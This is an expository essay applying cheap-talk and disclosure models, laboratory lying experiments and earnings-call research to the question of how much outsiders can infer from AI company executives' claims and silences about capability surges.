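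*Cheap Talk*, a set of slides by Sobel (2007), summarizes work by Ying Chen and Navin Kartik on what happens when some speakers are always honest, or when everyone faces a small penalty for lying. In these models, if speakers babble by all sending the same message, it has to be the highest one available. An industry in which every company says that AGI is close would fit this pattern, and their agreement would not show that they were right.

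In Crawford and Sobel's setup, the executive knows exactly how strong his model is, its strength is a single number, and the investor knows his bias. None of these assumptions holds for AI companies. A company may need months of testing to find out what a model can do, and a model can be far ahead in mathematics but ordinary at office work.

Executives' statements lose the most information when outsiders don't know the speaker's bias. An executive may want to sound strong in the month before a funding round and harmless in the month before a Senate hearing, and outsiders often don't know which pressure he feels. "High" means the top 0.53 of the range from one speaker, the top 0.13 from another and nothing from a third. An investor who can't tell which speaker she is listening to has to average over the three, and if she thinks most executives are like the third, her average will be close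 to what she believed before.

### Several audiences for the same words

An executive's podcast interview reaches investors, possible recruits, rivals and regulators at the same time. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied how having to tell two audiences the same thing affects a speaker's honesty. In their model, there are two possible states of the world, and each audience chooses between two actions, one suited to each state. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each audience. He can be believed in public only if, in each state, telling the truth gives him at least as high a payoff as lying.

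In this example, the two states are a surge and no surge. The table gives invented figures for how much an executive gains when an audience believes the truth rather than the opposite. A negative figure means the executive would rather deceive that audience.

| Audience | If there is a surge | If there is no surge |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | +3 | −2 |
| Regulators | −2 | +3 |
| Both together | +1 | +1 |

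In private, this executive would always claim a surge to investors and deny one to regulators, so neither group could learn anything from him. In public, where both groups hear him, these incentives oppose each other, and he does best by telling the truth whether or not there is a surge. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. Their examples include a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

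Adding recruits to the table can remove the incentive to be honest. Recruits react to a surge much as investors do, so suppose that convincing them of the truth is worth +2 with a surge and −2 without one. The totals become +3 and −1, so an executive without a surge would claim one, and public statements would be worthless again. Unlike investors, however, recruits see the internal models soon after they join and can leave if the company misled them. If deceiving them therefore gains the company only 0.5, the totals are +3 and +0.5, and executives again have an incentive to be honest.

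A second audience can also make an otherwise honest speaker less honest, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. In their example, the writer of a recommendation letter may be less frank if the candidate will read it. An AI company might be candid in private with government testers because it wants their help protecting a model from theft, yet say nothing reliable in public, where investors are listening. Officials briefed privately may then know much more than the public, even if the company's public statements cover the same subject.

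An executive may also stay vague because of how his audiences would respond. Suppose that investors will back a company at a 10% chance of a surge, because the possible gains are enormous, while regulators will step in only above 50%. If everyone starts out believing the chance is 10% and learns nothing more, investors back the company and regulators stay away. On the figures in the first table, the executive then gets 3 whether or not a surge is coming, compared with 1 if he tells the truth. He therefore prefers to reveal nothing, even though honest public talk was possible.

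Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss in the same position, with two employees who each hope for one promotion. Both will stay as long as neither knows who will get it, so the boss remains "inscrutable." Altman's statement that "we know how to build AGI" would serve this purpose well, because it encourages investors to hope for a surge without giving a regulator a definite capability to act on. But someone who was merely excited could say the same thing, so the statement's vagueness does not prove a strategy.

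The model also makes denials harder to interpret. Amodei's remark that "I don't believe we're basically at AGI" worked against his interest with investors, but it may have helped him with regulators. How much a listener should believe it depends on which audience mattered more to him that day, which outsiders can only guess.

The model fits the AI industry badly in two ways. It assumes that each audience cares only about its own choice, but investors in an AI company also have to worry about what regulators will do. They may not welcome news of a surge if the surge would lead to a ban on sales. Executives can also address audiences separately, with one emphasis in an essay and another in a pitch to investors, although leaks and transcripts limit how far the two versions can differ.

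### Reputation and distant forecasts

A speaker who will need the same listeners again has something to lose by misleading them. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a listener who must decide whether to trust a speaker who may share the listener's interests or oppose them. The speaker can show which only by how he behaves, and he benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information.

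An untrustworthy speaker has the same reason to be accurate for a while. He builds up trust, then exploits it with a lie when the stakes are high enough. A long record of truthful small claims is therefore least reassuring when a false claim would earn the most, such as just before a large sale of shares.

Reputation restrains a speaker only as far as he expects listeners to catch him, and to catch him while he still cares. For someone considering an exaggeration, the comparison is

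gain now versus chance of exposure × value of reputation × discount for delay

Suppose an executive gains 1 by exaggerating and has a 90% chance of being exposed and losing a reputation worth 5. Each year of delay reduces the weight of that future loss by a fifth. If the public can check the claim in one year, the expected loss is 0.9 × 5 × 0.8, or 3.6, which exceeds the gain. If the check comes in ten years, the discount factor is about 0.11 and the expected loss falls to 0.48. The gain exceeds the expected loss once the check is at least seven years away.

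Vague wording lowers the first factor as well. If there is only a 30% chance that anyone will agree the ten-year forecast has failed, the expected loss is 0.16. The executive may have left the company by then, and people will also judge him by the many other claims he has made. A sincere forecaster would risk just as little by making the same distant prediction, so it does not help a listener tell whether the executive is sincere.

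Altman's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was about two and a half years away when he set it, near enough for failure to be damaging. But OpenAI will decide what counts as meeting the goal. With the same invented figures, exaggerating about something that far away benefits the speaker only if the chance of exposure is below about 35%.

These calculations assume that exposure harms the speaker. Anthropic's growth despite its contradictions gives some reason to doubt this. According to Sobel's survey, concern for reputation can also make speech less informative. For example, an executive accused of peddling hype might play down a real surge in capabilities to seem sober.

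### Why silence can be bad news

A speaker who can send any message has little need to be silent. Silence becomes informative when the speaker can prove what he says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides the theory of communication into two main branches on this point: cheap talk, and games in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. An AI company enters the second kind of game when it lets METR test an internal model, or publishes a proof by that model, which any mathematician can check.

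Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, each showed in 1981 that almost nobody stays silent when disclosure is free and provable. Imagine many companies whose models are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and investors who value each company at its model's expected quality, given what they know. If all the companies are silent, investors value each at 0.5. Every company above 0.5 then gains by proving its model's quality. Those still silent average 0.25, so companies above 0.25 disclose too, which lowers the silent average to 0.125. This *unravelling* continues until only a company at the very bottom has no reason to disclose. Investors can then infer that a silent company has a model of the lowest quality.

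Sobel's survey illustrates the limits of demonstration with a pianist, who can show that she plays at least as well as she just did but cannot prove that she plays no better, since she might have held back. Similarly, a company can demonstrate a model's strength to investors, and that kind of proof is enough to start unravelling, but it cannot show regulators by demonstration alone that the model lacks a dangerous skill.

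Unravelling happens only if disclosure is costless, listeners know that the company has something to disclose, and every audience rewards better news. Listeners must also follow the reasoning to its end, which real people may not do. The first three conditions do not hold for AI companies, and each failure changes what listeners can infer from silence.

### Costly proof and ignorant speakers

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition for the company at the cut-off T, which must be indifferent between proving its strength and staying silent:

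T − c = average strength of companies below T

The left side is the company's value if it discloses, minus the cost c. The right side is what investors will pay for a silent company. If strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average strength below T is T/2. At a cost of 0.2, the condition becomes T − 0.2 = T/2, so T is 0.4. Companies below 0.4 stay silent, and investors value them at 0.2. Silence still lowers an investor's estimate from 0.5 to 0.2, and it rules out a surge. If the cost reached 0.5, no company would disclose and silence would carry no information.

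The fee for an outside test probably matters less to an AI company than what competitors learn from it. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* analyses a firm that has found a cheaper way to produce its goods. Disclosing the discovery discourages a rival by showing that the firm is now a stronger competitor, but it also gives the rival some of the knowledge. An AI company would therefore like to prove that its model is strong without revealing how the company built it.

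Verrecchia assumes that disclosure costs every company the same amount, an assumption that Smith says is commonly criticized. It fits AI companies poorly, because a company with an ordinary model has few secrets to lose.

The other classic explanation for silence is that the speaker may have no information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) set out to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In Smith's version, the manager has no information with some probability p, and if he has none, he cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and hope investors think he has no information.

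If p is 20% and strengths are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, informed companies below about 0.31 stay silent and the rest disclose. Investors value a silent company at 0.31 because some silent companies don't yet know how strong their models are, and those models are average as a group. The cut-off rises to 0.41 when p is 50%, because a company can hide more bad news when outsiders are less sure that it knows anything.

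Smith suggests that Dye's model suits drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times outsiders cannot observe. Outsiders likewise seldom know whether a large training run has finished or whether the company has tested the resulting model, so a month of silence may mean only that the company does not yet know how well the model performs. But a company that has used a model internally for six months surely knows something about it, so a cost of disclosure better explains its silence.

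### When the strongest companies also hide

In both models it is the weak who hide. An AI company with a surge has its own reasons to keep quiet, since a provable leap would attract imitators and regulators. Return to the disclosure cost of 0.2, and suppose that companies above 0.8 also stay silent. The silent group now consists of everyone below T and everyone above 0.8. Its average strength is

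(T²/2 + 0.18) ÷ (T + 0.2)

where 0.18 is the contribution of the companies above 0.8 and 0.2 is their number, as a share of the whole. Setting this equal to T − 0.2 gives T² = 0.44, so T is about 0.66.

Because some strong companies stay silent, investors think better of silent companies, and many middling companies that would have disclosed now stay silent too. Only companies between 0.66 and 0.80, about 14% of the total, still disclose. The silent companies average 0.46, close to the 0.50 that investors assumed at the start, so an investor can conclude little about a silent company except that it is outside that band.

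| What happens | Which companies are silent | Average strength of the silent | Chance that a silent company is above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure costs 0.2 | Those below 0.4 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 20% of companies know nothing | The ignorant, and informed ones below 0.31 | 0.31 | 9% |
| Disclosure costs 0.2 and the strongest hide | Those below 0.66 or above 0.8 | 0.46 | 23% |

The prior chance of a model above 0.8 was 20%. Silence is therefore strong evidence against a very strong model in the first case and very weak evidence for one in the third, where the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. An outsider who cannot tell which case applies cannot be sure whether silence should raise or lower their estimate of that chance.

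The third case assumes that the strongest companies want to hide. A company at 1.0 would be worth 0.8 after paying to disclose and only 0.46 if it stayed silent, so hiding makes sense only if attention from rivals and regulators would cost it at least another 0.34. For a company at 0.8, the extra cost need only be 0.14. A company about to sell shares may prefer a high valuation to secrecy, while one with plenty of cash may not. If only companies above 0.9 hide, the lower cut-off falls to 0.59 and the silent average to 0.39, so silence becomes moderately bad news again.

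Accounting theorists have derived the same pattern by modelling an opponent's behaviour. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which another party can harm the firm and is more likely to do so when the firm's news is good. In some of the model's equilibria, firms disclose only moderate values. Smith adds that the outcome depends on whether a firm's good news is also good for its rivals. A firm benefits from announcing news that would discourage rivals, such as a lead they cannot copy, and from withholding news that would draw them in, such as proof of a huge market.

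A company with good news may also stay silent because boasting would make it look weak. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2018) models this for listeners who have some information of their own. Among speakers with the same good news, the weakest gain the most from announcing it, so an announcement can count against the speaker. Silence is possible when the standard is easy to meet or expectations are already high, but when the standard is hard enough, everyone who meets it discloses. A company widely believed to lead the field might therefore not publicise a good score on an old test, whereas a little-known competitor would.

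All these inferences depend on the listener knowing that a company had a chance to disclose something. If a company has published its models' scores on the same test with every release and then leaves them out, its audience can notice the omission and interpret it. Outsiders have no way to notice the silence of a company that has never published such scores and has trained an internal model nobody outside has heard of.

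## Laboratory and field tests of how people read claims and silence

In models of cheap talk, speakers exaggerate whenever it benefits them, and in disclosure models, listeners notice an omission and fully work out what it implies. Economists have tested both assumptions on people playing for small sums, and the second on film audiences as well. Speakers are more honest than the models predict, and many listeners trust both claims and silence too much.

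### A guessing game with a biased speaker

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer drew a number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it only to the speaker. The speaker sent the listener a true or false message about the number, and the listener then chose an action from 1 to 9. The listener earned most if the action matched the number, while the speaker earned most if the action exceeded it by a fixed bias, which both players knew. No two players met more than once, so a speaker could not build trust with a listener.

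The table compares the correlations the model predicts with those Cai and Wang found. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means knowing one does not help predict the other.

| Speaker's bias | Rounds played | Secret number and message: predicted, found | Message and listener's action: predicted, found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 |
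| 1.2 | 70 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 |
| 2 | 390 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 |
| 4 | 580 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 |

Communication got worse as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. At a bias of 4, half the width of the range, the only equilibrium in their theory is babbling, where messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. But the students who spoke still revealed something about the number, and those who listened relied on what they heard.

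Much of the speakers' extra honesty had no effect on listeners' decisions. At a bias of 4, the correlation between the secret number and the listener's action was only 0.21. At a bias of 2 it was 0.62, below the 0.71 that the model predicts. Cai and Wang attribute this to mismatched pairs, such as a listener who believed everything with a speaker who exaggerated, or a suspicious listener with an honest speaker.

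### What the highest claim was worth

The rounds with a bias of 4 come closest to an executive with a strong motive to exaggerate.

| Message | Times sent | Average secret number | Listeners' average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| "3" | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| "5" | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| "7" | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| "9" | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Speakers sent the top message, "9", in 57% of rounds. They sent it 83% of the time when they held a 9 and 51% when they held something lower, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Hearing "9" should therefore have raised a listener's estimate of the chance of a 9 from 19% to 28%. At these measured rates, the top message is only slightly more informative than a boast at the invented rates of 90% and 70% used earlier.

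The lowest message, "1", was much more informative. Speakers holding a 1 sent it only 17% of the time, but other speakers sent it less than 3% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 6.4. In this game, "1" is a statement against the speaker's interest, and the students' behaviour supports giving such statements extra weight.

The middle messages were misleading. A "5" pointed to a lower true number than a "3" did, because many speakers with a 1 added their bias of 4 to it. A moderate claim can thus be an exaggeration by someone who has very little to report.

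Listeners chose too high an action after every message except "1". In a session of 31 rounds, all with a bias of 4, Cai and Wang calculated what different habits would have earned against the speakers' actual behaviour, where a perfect guess was worth 110 points:

- A listener who believed every message would have averaged 58 points.
- One who ignored the messages and always chose 5 would have averaged 72.
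- One who discounted each message correctly would have averaged 77.

A listener who discounted correctly would choose 6 on hearing "9". Most of the benefit came from not believing the speaker, and comparatively little from working out how informative the message was. The students averaged 66, so they would have done better to ignore the messages entirely.

They did not improve with practice either, even though they saw the secret number after every round. Cai and Wang contrast this with an experiment by Blume and colleagues that ran for 60 rounds and showed players how other pairs had behaved. There, speakers became more cunning and listeners less gullible.

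Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar excess honesty in Taiwan using a five-number game and a simpler three-number one, so it is not peculiar to Californian students. It may not persist when speakers compete. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two speakers sent messages to the same listener at the same time, and neither the listener nor the other speaker knew what each speaker wanted. Both speakers exaggerated consistently, and they exaggerated more as the game went on, until communication broke down. Rival AI executives address the same investors, and outsiders can only guess their motives, so their situation is closer to this experiment than to Cai and Wang's.

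### Lying for one dollar and for ten

In the guessing game, a lie costs the listener money, but the game does not separate that harm from the speaker's gain. Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, varied the harm and the gain independently. One player knew how much each of two options would pay both players and told the other, truthfully or not, which option would earn her more. The second player then chose without knowing any of the amounts. The option that paid the speaker more always paid the listener less, so a selfish speaker who expected to be believed had a reason to lie.

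Some people might avoid the selfish option out of kindness rather than honesty, so Gneezy ran a second version in which the first player chose an option and the other player had no say. He carried out the first player's choice with 80% probability to keep the stakes comparable, since about 80% of listeners had followed the message in the first version.

| Speaker's gain from lying | Listener's loss | Speakers who lied | Players who chose the selfish option when no lie was needed |
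|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | about 90% |

When the listener's loss was fixed at $10, raising the speaker's gain from $1 to $10 tripled the rate of lying. Nearly half of the speakers still told the truth at the higher gain, though almost everyone took the money when they didn't have to lie to get it.

Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, offer a simpler account, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. Among people who wanted the selfish outcome, the share who lied (the third column divided by the fourth) was 55%, 40% and 57%, or roughly half each time. Neither Gneezy's data nor Hurkens and Kartik's own experiments could rule this account out.

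The two readings lead to different expectations about very large stakes. If people become less reluctant to lie as the gain grows, the billions that an AI company can raise might remove that reluctance completely. If half of all people never lie, the share of liars stops rising once everyone wants the outcome. In that case, if the honest half of executives claimed a capability surge only when they had one and the other half always claimed one, a claim would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise the chance of a surge from 10% to 18%. That is a modest rise, and the estimate that half never lie comes from experiments with ordinary participants. Raising money for a technology company may attract people who are more comfortable with exaggeration.

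Guilt may also depend on what the listener expects. *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) explains Gneezy's results by supposing that a speaker feels guilt in proportion to the listener's disappointment, which is how far her payoff falls below what she expected. If she expects $8, receiving $5 instead of $6 adds $1 to her disappointment. Receiving $5 instead of $15 adds only $3, because $15 would not have disappointed her at all. The gain from lying is ten times larger in the third row of the table than in the first, but the guilt is only three times larger, so more people lie.

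On this theory, people can lie without remorse to anyone who expects it. Battigalli and colleagues give the examples of used-car sales, politicians' promises and the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who wrote that he never lies outside poker but misreports his past hands to opponents as part of the game. An executive who assumes that investors already discount hype might feel just as free to exaggerate to them, but tell the truth to a government tester who takes him at his word. The theory fits Gneezy's numbers, but Battigalli and colleagues based their argument on results they already had.

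### Silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument with a simple game of disclosure between a speaker and a listener. Speakers disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many listeners were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they received repeated feedback. Speakers' stated beliefs about how listeners would respond were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld.

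Trusting listeners are enough to stop unravelling, even when disclosure costs nothing. Return to the companies whose models are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and suppose that half of investors think silence means nothing and value a silent company at 0.5. The other half reason correctly: if companies below a cut-off T stay silent, they value a silent one at T/2. If the market value is the average of the two, the company at the cut-off is indifferent when

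T = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × T/2

so T is 1/3. A third of companies keep quiet. Their models average 0.17, but the market values them at 0.33. The investors who reason correctly still gain by treating silence as bad news, and they gain because the others do not.

### Films that critics could not see in advance

Hollywood provides a field test with real money at stake. Studios normally show a film to critics before its release but sometimes withhold it, which is called cold opening. If filmgoers reasoned as the unravelling argument assumes, they would take a missing review as a sign of a bad film, and studios would gain nothing from cold opening.

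Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics before release. Critics later ranked these films on average 32 percentile points below the others, so withholding was a sign of low quality. Yet withheld films earned 20–30% more at the American box office than reviewed films of similar quality, after allowing for budget, advertising, number of cinemas, stars and genre. Filmgoers also rated them lower than the critics' scores would suggest, as one would expect if they had hoped for something better.

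The studios did not choose at random which films to withhold from critics, and Brown and colleagues caution that the link may not be causal. A studio may withhold a film that would draw an audience whatever critics thought, and an acclaimed film would probably earn no more without its reviews. The extra revenue was also concentrated in 2006–2009, and the estimate for 2000–2005 was too small to distinguish from zero.

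Two details favour the explanation that audiences missed the signal. An early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covered 856 films, found that films withheld from critics earned a 15% premium at home but none in foreign markets or DVD sales. Reviews are normally available by the time a film reaches DVD, so withholding it from critics can no longer help. Studios also withheld about 6% of films in the earlier years but 18% in the later ones, as though they had learned that it worked. The published version, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), put the premium at 10–30% and also said that selection might explain part of it.

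Filmgoers get feedback on every ticket they buy, but a decade of it did not stop them from misjudging films that studios hid from critics. A likely reason is that people disappointed by a bad film may never learn that critics were kept from seeing it, so they have no reason to connect the two.

### How far the results apply to AI executives

Outsiders who follow AI companies have less chance to learn than Cai and Wang's listeners, who saw the right answer within minutes. They may wait years to find out what an internal model could do, or never find out. If many people misread silence until they get repeated feedback, the public will probably misread AI companies' silence too.

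Dealing with the same people repeatedly also affects speakers. Executives address the same investors, staff and officials for years, so concern for their reputations could make them either more honest or more guarded than the students in Cai and Wang's experiment, who never had the same partner twice.

Laboratory stakes are many orders of magnitude smaller than an executive's. The most successful player in Cai and Wang's 31-round session earned about $45, plus a $5 show-up fee, while an executive's words can affect billions of dollars. An executive may also believe that exaggeration harms nobody in particular, because the losses fall on many investors he will never meet. In Gneezy's experiment the listener was also anonymous, but the speaker knew exactly how much the listener would lose.

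The speakers in these experiments all wanted listeners to think well of what they had. None of them was like a company that hides its strongest model to avoid regulators or imitators. Listeners who learned in Jin and colleagues' game to treat silence as bad news would wrongly infer that such a company had only weak models.

Executives may also believe their own exaggerations. In the main experiments the speaker knew the truth exactly, so a false message was a lie. Cai and Wang ran one session in which the speaker's information was correct 90% of the time and otherwise random, and people behaved much as they did when it was always correct. But random error is different from optimism. An executive who sincerely overrates his model can mislead people even if he is strongly averse to lying, because he is saying what he believes.

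Listeners with more experience and more to lose might do better than students and filmgoers. Fund managers and analysts question executives every quarter, see the results a few months later and lose money when they are fooled. Records of earnings calls show how these listeners respond when an executive declines to answer.

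## What company records show about tone, silence and early announcements

Most large companies listed in the United States hold a quarterly conference call in which executives present results and then take questions from analysts. Researchers can compare what executives said or refused to say on these calls with what later happened to their companies.

### Unanswered questions

Everyone on a call can hear an executive refuse to answer a question, whereas filmgoers may never learn that a studio withheld a film from critics. Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen (2010), in *Does Silence Speak?*, found that managers regularly leave questions unanswered and that investors take this as bad news, as the unravelling argument predicts.

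The investors' reaction does not prove that the news was bad. Hollander and colleagues found that the best predictors of an unanswered question were the company's size, age and performance, its exposure to lawsuits, how much its chief executive gained from a higher share price, and whether analysts were active in the questioning. An outsider could know most of this before the call. If a refusal was likely anyway, it reveals little about what the executive is withholding.

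Refusals are also common. In *Non-answers during Conference Calls*, Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina used linguistic analysis to flag replies in which a manager explicitly declined to answer. They found that managers gave non-answers to about 11% of questions, a rate that was stable over time and similar across industries. If refusals were independent, a call with ten questions would have a 69% chance of including at least one refusal and about a 9% chance of including three or more.

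Companies were less willing to answer when competition was more intense, and more willing before they raised capital. The same researchers, in a 2019 piece for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also point to fear of legal liability as a reason for not answering. Financially distressed firms gave fewer non-answers after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, when they badly needed investors' confidence.

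Amodei's refusals to give Patel exact figures for Anthropic are therefore what one would expect from any company with strong rivals. An outsider would learn more if an executive stopped answering a question they used to answer while competition and legal risk stayed the same.

### Measuring tone

The usual way to measure tone is to count positive and negative words, but the result depends heavily on the word list. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) tested the widely used Harvard Dictionary on a large sample of American companies' annual reports from 1994 to 2008. Almost three-quarters of the words the dictionary counted as negative were not negative in a financial context. Notre Dame Business gives "liability" and "expense" as examples, since every company has both. Loughran and McDonald compiled their own list of 2,337 negative words for business use.

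They later found the same problem with a program called Diction. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (2015), they estimated that Diction probably misclassified about 83% of the words it counted as optimistic in annual reports and 70% of those it counted as pessimistic. It counted "power", "security" and "authority" as optimistic, and "not" and "no" made up more than 45% of its pessimistic count.

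Word lists made for finance would probably fail in the same way on AI executives' statements. In accounting a "loss" is bad news, but AI researchers use the word for a measure of a model's error. "Power" often means electricity. An analyst who applied a standard list to Altman's interviews might mistake a change of subject for a change of tone.

Even an accurate count of positive and negative words does not separate hype from good news, because executives of thriving companies have reason to sound cheerful. *Tone Management* (Huang, Teoh and Zhang, 2014) therefore estimates how positive an earnings press release should be, given the company's performance, risk and complexity. It calls the difference between the actual and expected tone *abnormal positive tone*. For example, if positive words exceed negative words by 2% of all words in releases from companies with similar results, and by 3%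 in one company's release, that company's abnormal tone is one percentage point.

Huang and colleagues found that share prices rose at once when tone was abnormally positive, but that a negative reaction came later. The companies' future earnings and cash flows also tended to be worse. Tone was more positive than expected around share offerings and acquisitions, when executives want a high share price, and less positive around grants of stock options, when they benefit from a low one.

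Abnormal tone includes everything the estimate leaves out, and some of that could be real news that has not yet reached the accounts, such as a breakthrough in an unreleased AI model. But if good news had been the main cause of the abnormally positive tone in these companies, their later earnings should have been better than expected, not worse.

A negative tone seems to be a more reliable signal than a positive one. After controlling for the press release and the analysts' questions, an increase in negative words in conference calls strongly predicts lower earnings and greater uncertainty, but a decrease only weakly predicts the opposite. Similarly, in Cai and Wang's laboratory game, the lowest message was much more informative than the highest.

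### Executives whose companies later restated their accounts

Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, looked for signs of lying in 29,663 call transcripts from September 2003 to May 2007. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later published a serious correction to that quarter's accounts, known as a restatement. They assumed that chief executives and chief financial officers knew the original figures were wrong. They trained a statistical model on 19 features of each executive's language and tested it on other calls.

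The table shows the results for chief executives when the model flags roughly the most suspicious tenth of calls. The three definitions of deception are ordered from loosest to strictest, and the last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| What later happened | Share of all calls | Deceptive calls flagged | Other calls flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance of deception after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
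| A restatement with a warning sign, such as a change of auditor | 13.6% | 14.4% | 9.5% | 1.5 | 19% |
| A restatement with signs of irregularity, such as an investigation or a class action | 7.9% | 19.1% | 9.2% | 2.1 | 15% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged fraud or material misstatement | 1.6% | 24.7% | 9.9% | 2.5 | 4% |

The model did better than chance, and at least as well as models based on the companies' accounts. But under the strictest definition of deception, it missed three-quarters of the deceptive calls, and about 96% of the calls it flagged were not deceptive. A single alarm from an equally good detector of capability surges would raise the estimated probability of a surge from 10% to about 22%.

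Deceptive chief executives used more extremely positive words, such as "fantastic", more appeals to shared knowledge, such as "you know", and fewer words expressing anxiety. Under the strictest definition, 29 additional extremely positive words in a speech of typical length multiplied the odds of deception by about 3.5. The average chief executive used only 21 such words in a whole call, so 29 more would be a large change in style.

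Some of these signs did not apply to other executives in the same companies. Deceptive chief financial officers did not use extremely positive words more often, but they used more negations and, in the cases that led to SEC allegations, more words that were extremely negative. Since the signs differed between executives presenting the same accounts, they may well differ between a chief financial officer in 2005 and the head of an AI company today.

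Larcker and Zakolyukina compared executives with each other, so their model would tend to flag a chief executive who called everything fantastic in every call. Outsiders could avoid this mistake by comparing each speaker with their own *baseline*, or what they usually say. The labels had errors too. Some executives may not have known their accounts were wrong, and some false accounts may have gone undetected.

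Listeners respond to strong language whether or not it is honest. In *Hyperbole or Reality?*, Bochkay, Hales and Chava (2020) built a dictionary of extreme words. They found that investors traded more around calls in which managers used more of these words, after allowing for whether the tone was positive or negative. An executive who wants attention therefore has a reason to use extreme words even when there is little news.

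### Talk before a share offering

In *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (2000), Lang and Lundholm studied listed companies that sold additional shares. Six months before the offering, these companies began disclosing much more, especially in the categories over which they had the most discretion. Their current and future earnings did not explain the increase. It tended to be largest when existing shareholders were also selling shares in the offering.

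Share price movements suggest that some of the extra disclosure was hype. Before the offerings, prices rose both at companies that had increased disclosure and at those that had kept it steady. When the companies announced their offerings, prices fell only slightly at those with steady disclosure but much further at the others. Investors seem to have realised then why they had been hearing so much good news. Lang and Lundholm present hype as a possible explanation, since the companies chose how much to disclose and may have differed in other ways.

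The companies did not make more forward-looking statements, which securities law discourages before an offering. American rules restrict disclosure during a "quiet period". According to *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry*, this period is thought to run from when a company first considers an offering until the offering is complete. The rules are deliberately vague, which gives the SEC more freedom to pursue suspected violations. A company about to sell shares may therefore publicise its products more while its executives make fewer forecasts.

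Both changes can happen even if the company's technology stays the same, so an outsider should expect them around an event such as Anthropic's share offering in November 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive makes an unusually bold claim in 60% of months with a surge and 20% of months without one. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a bold claim raises the chance of a surge from 10% to 25%. In the six months before an offering, those rates might rise to 80% and 60%. The ratio then falls to 1.33, and the same claim raises the chance from 10% to only 13%.

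### Exaggerated AI claims by ordinary companies

Researchers have recently applied these methods to companies' claims about AI. *AI washing* means exaggerating or inventing an investment in AI. To look for it, *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what 721 listed American companies said about AI with how many AI specialists they employed between 2016 and mid-2024.

Li measured talk by counting AI-related terms in executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls, using ChatGPT to keep only passages about the company's own current AI work. Li measured action by using employees' résumés to calculate the share of a company's positions that involved AI. Companies with more AI staff than usual later filed more AI patents, while companies that talked about AI more than usual later filed slightly fewer.

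The table shows how much a company's share of AI staff differed, in standard deviations (a measure of spread), after its AI talk rose by one standard deviation.

| Comparison | Four quarters after the talk | Eight quarters after the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Across companies | 0.113 | 0.116 |
| Each company against its own average | −0.002 | 0.003 |
| The same, before 2019 only | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| The same, after 2019 only | 0.006 | 0.002 |

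Companies that talked more about AI tended to employ more AI specialists later, probably because of lasting differences in features such as size and research spending. When a company talked more than usual, however, it did not hire more of them afterward. Before 2019, a company's talk did predict some of its later hiring, but the link faded as more companies began to talk about AI.

In Li's data, an unusual amount of AI talk did not predict what the company would do next. Comparing executives with their own baselines removes differences between habitually bold and habitually cautious speakers, but the change that remains may be uninformative.

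However, hiring is an imperfect measure of AI investment. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a company could change how it worked by paying for an outside model, without employing any AI specialists. Li excluded passages about outsourcing but relied on ChatGPT to classify them correctly.

Executives' financial incentives explain some of their talk about AI. Li compared the fifth of companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price with the fifth whose chief executives had the least. After ChatGPT's release, AI talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more in the first group, while the difference in AI hiring was less than a tenth of that. In a later conference poster, Li found that AI talk rose sharply on calls held in the week before a share offering, but AI staffing did not rise. Investors rewarded AI talk on those calls about seven times as much as at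 other times.

A rise of one standard deviation in AI talk brought a share-price gain of about 0.2% over three days, but within a year this had become a loss of 1.9%. An executive who planned to sell shares soon would still have benefited from talking about AI. More AI staff brought no immediate gain, but a gain of 9.3% over twelve months.

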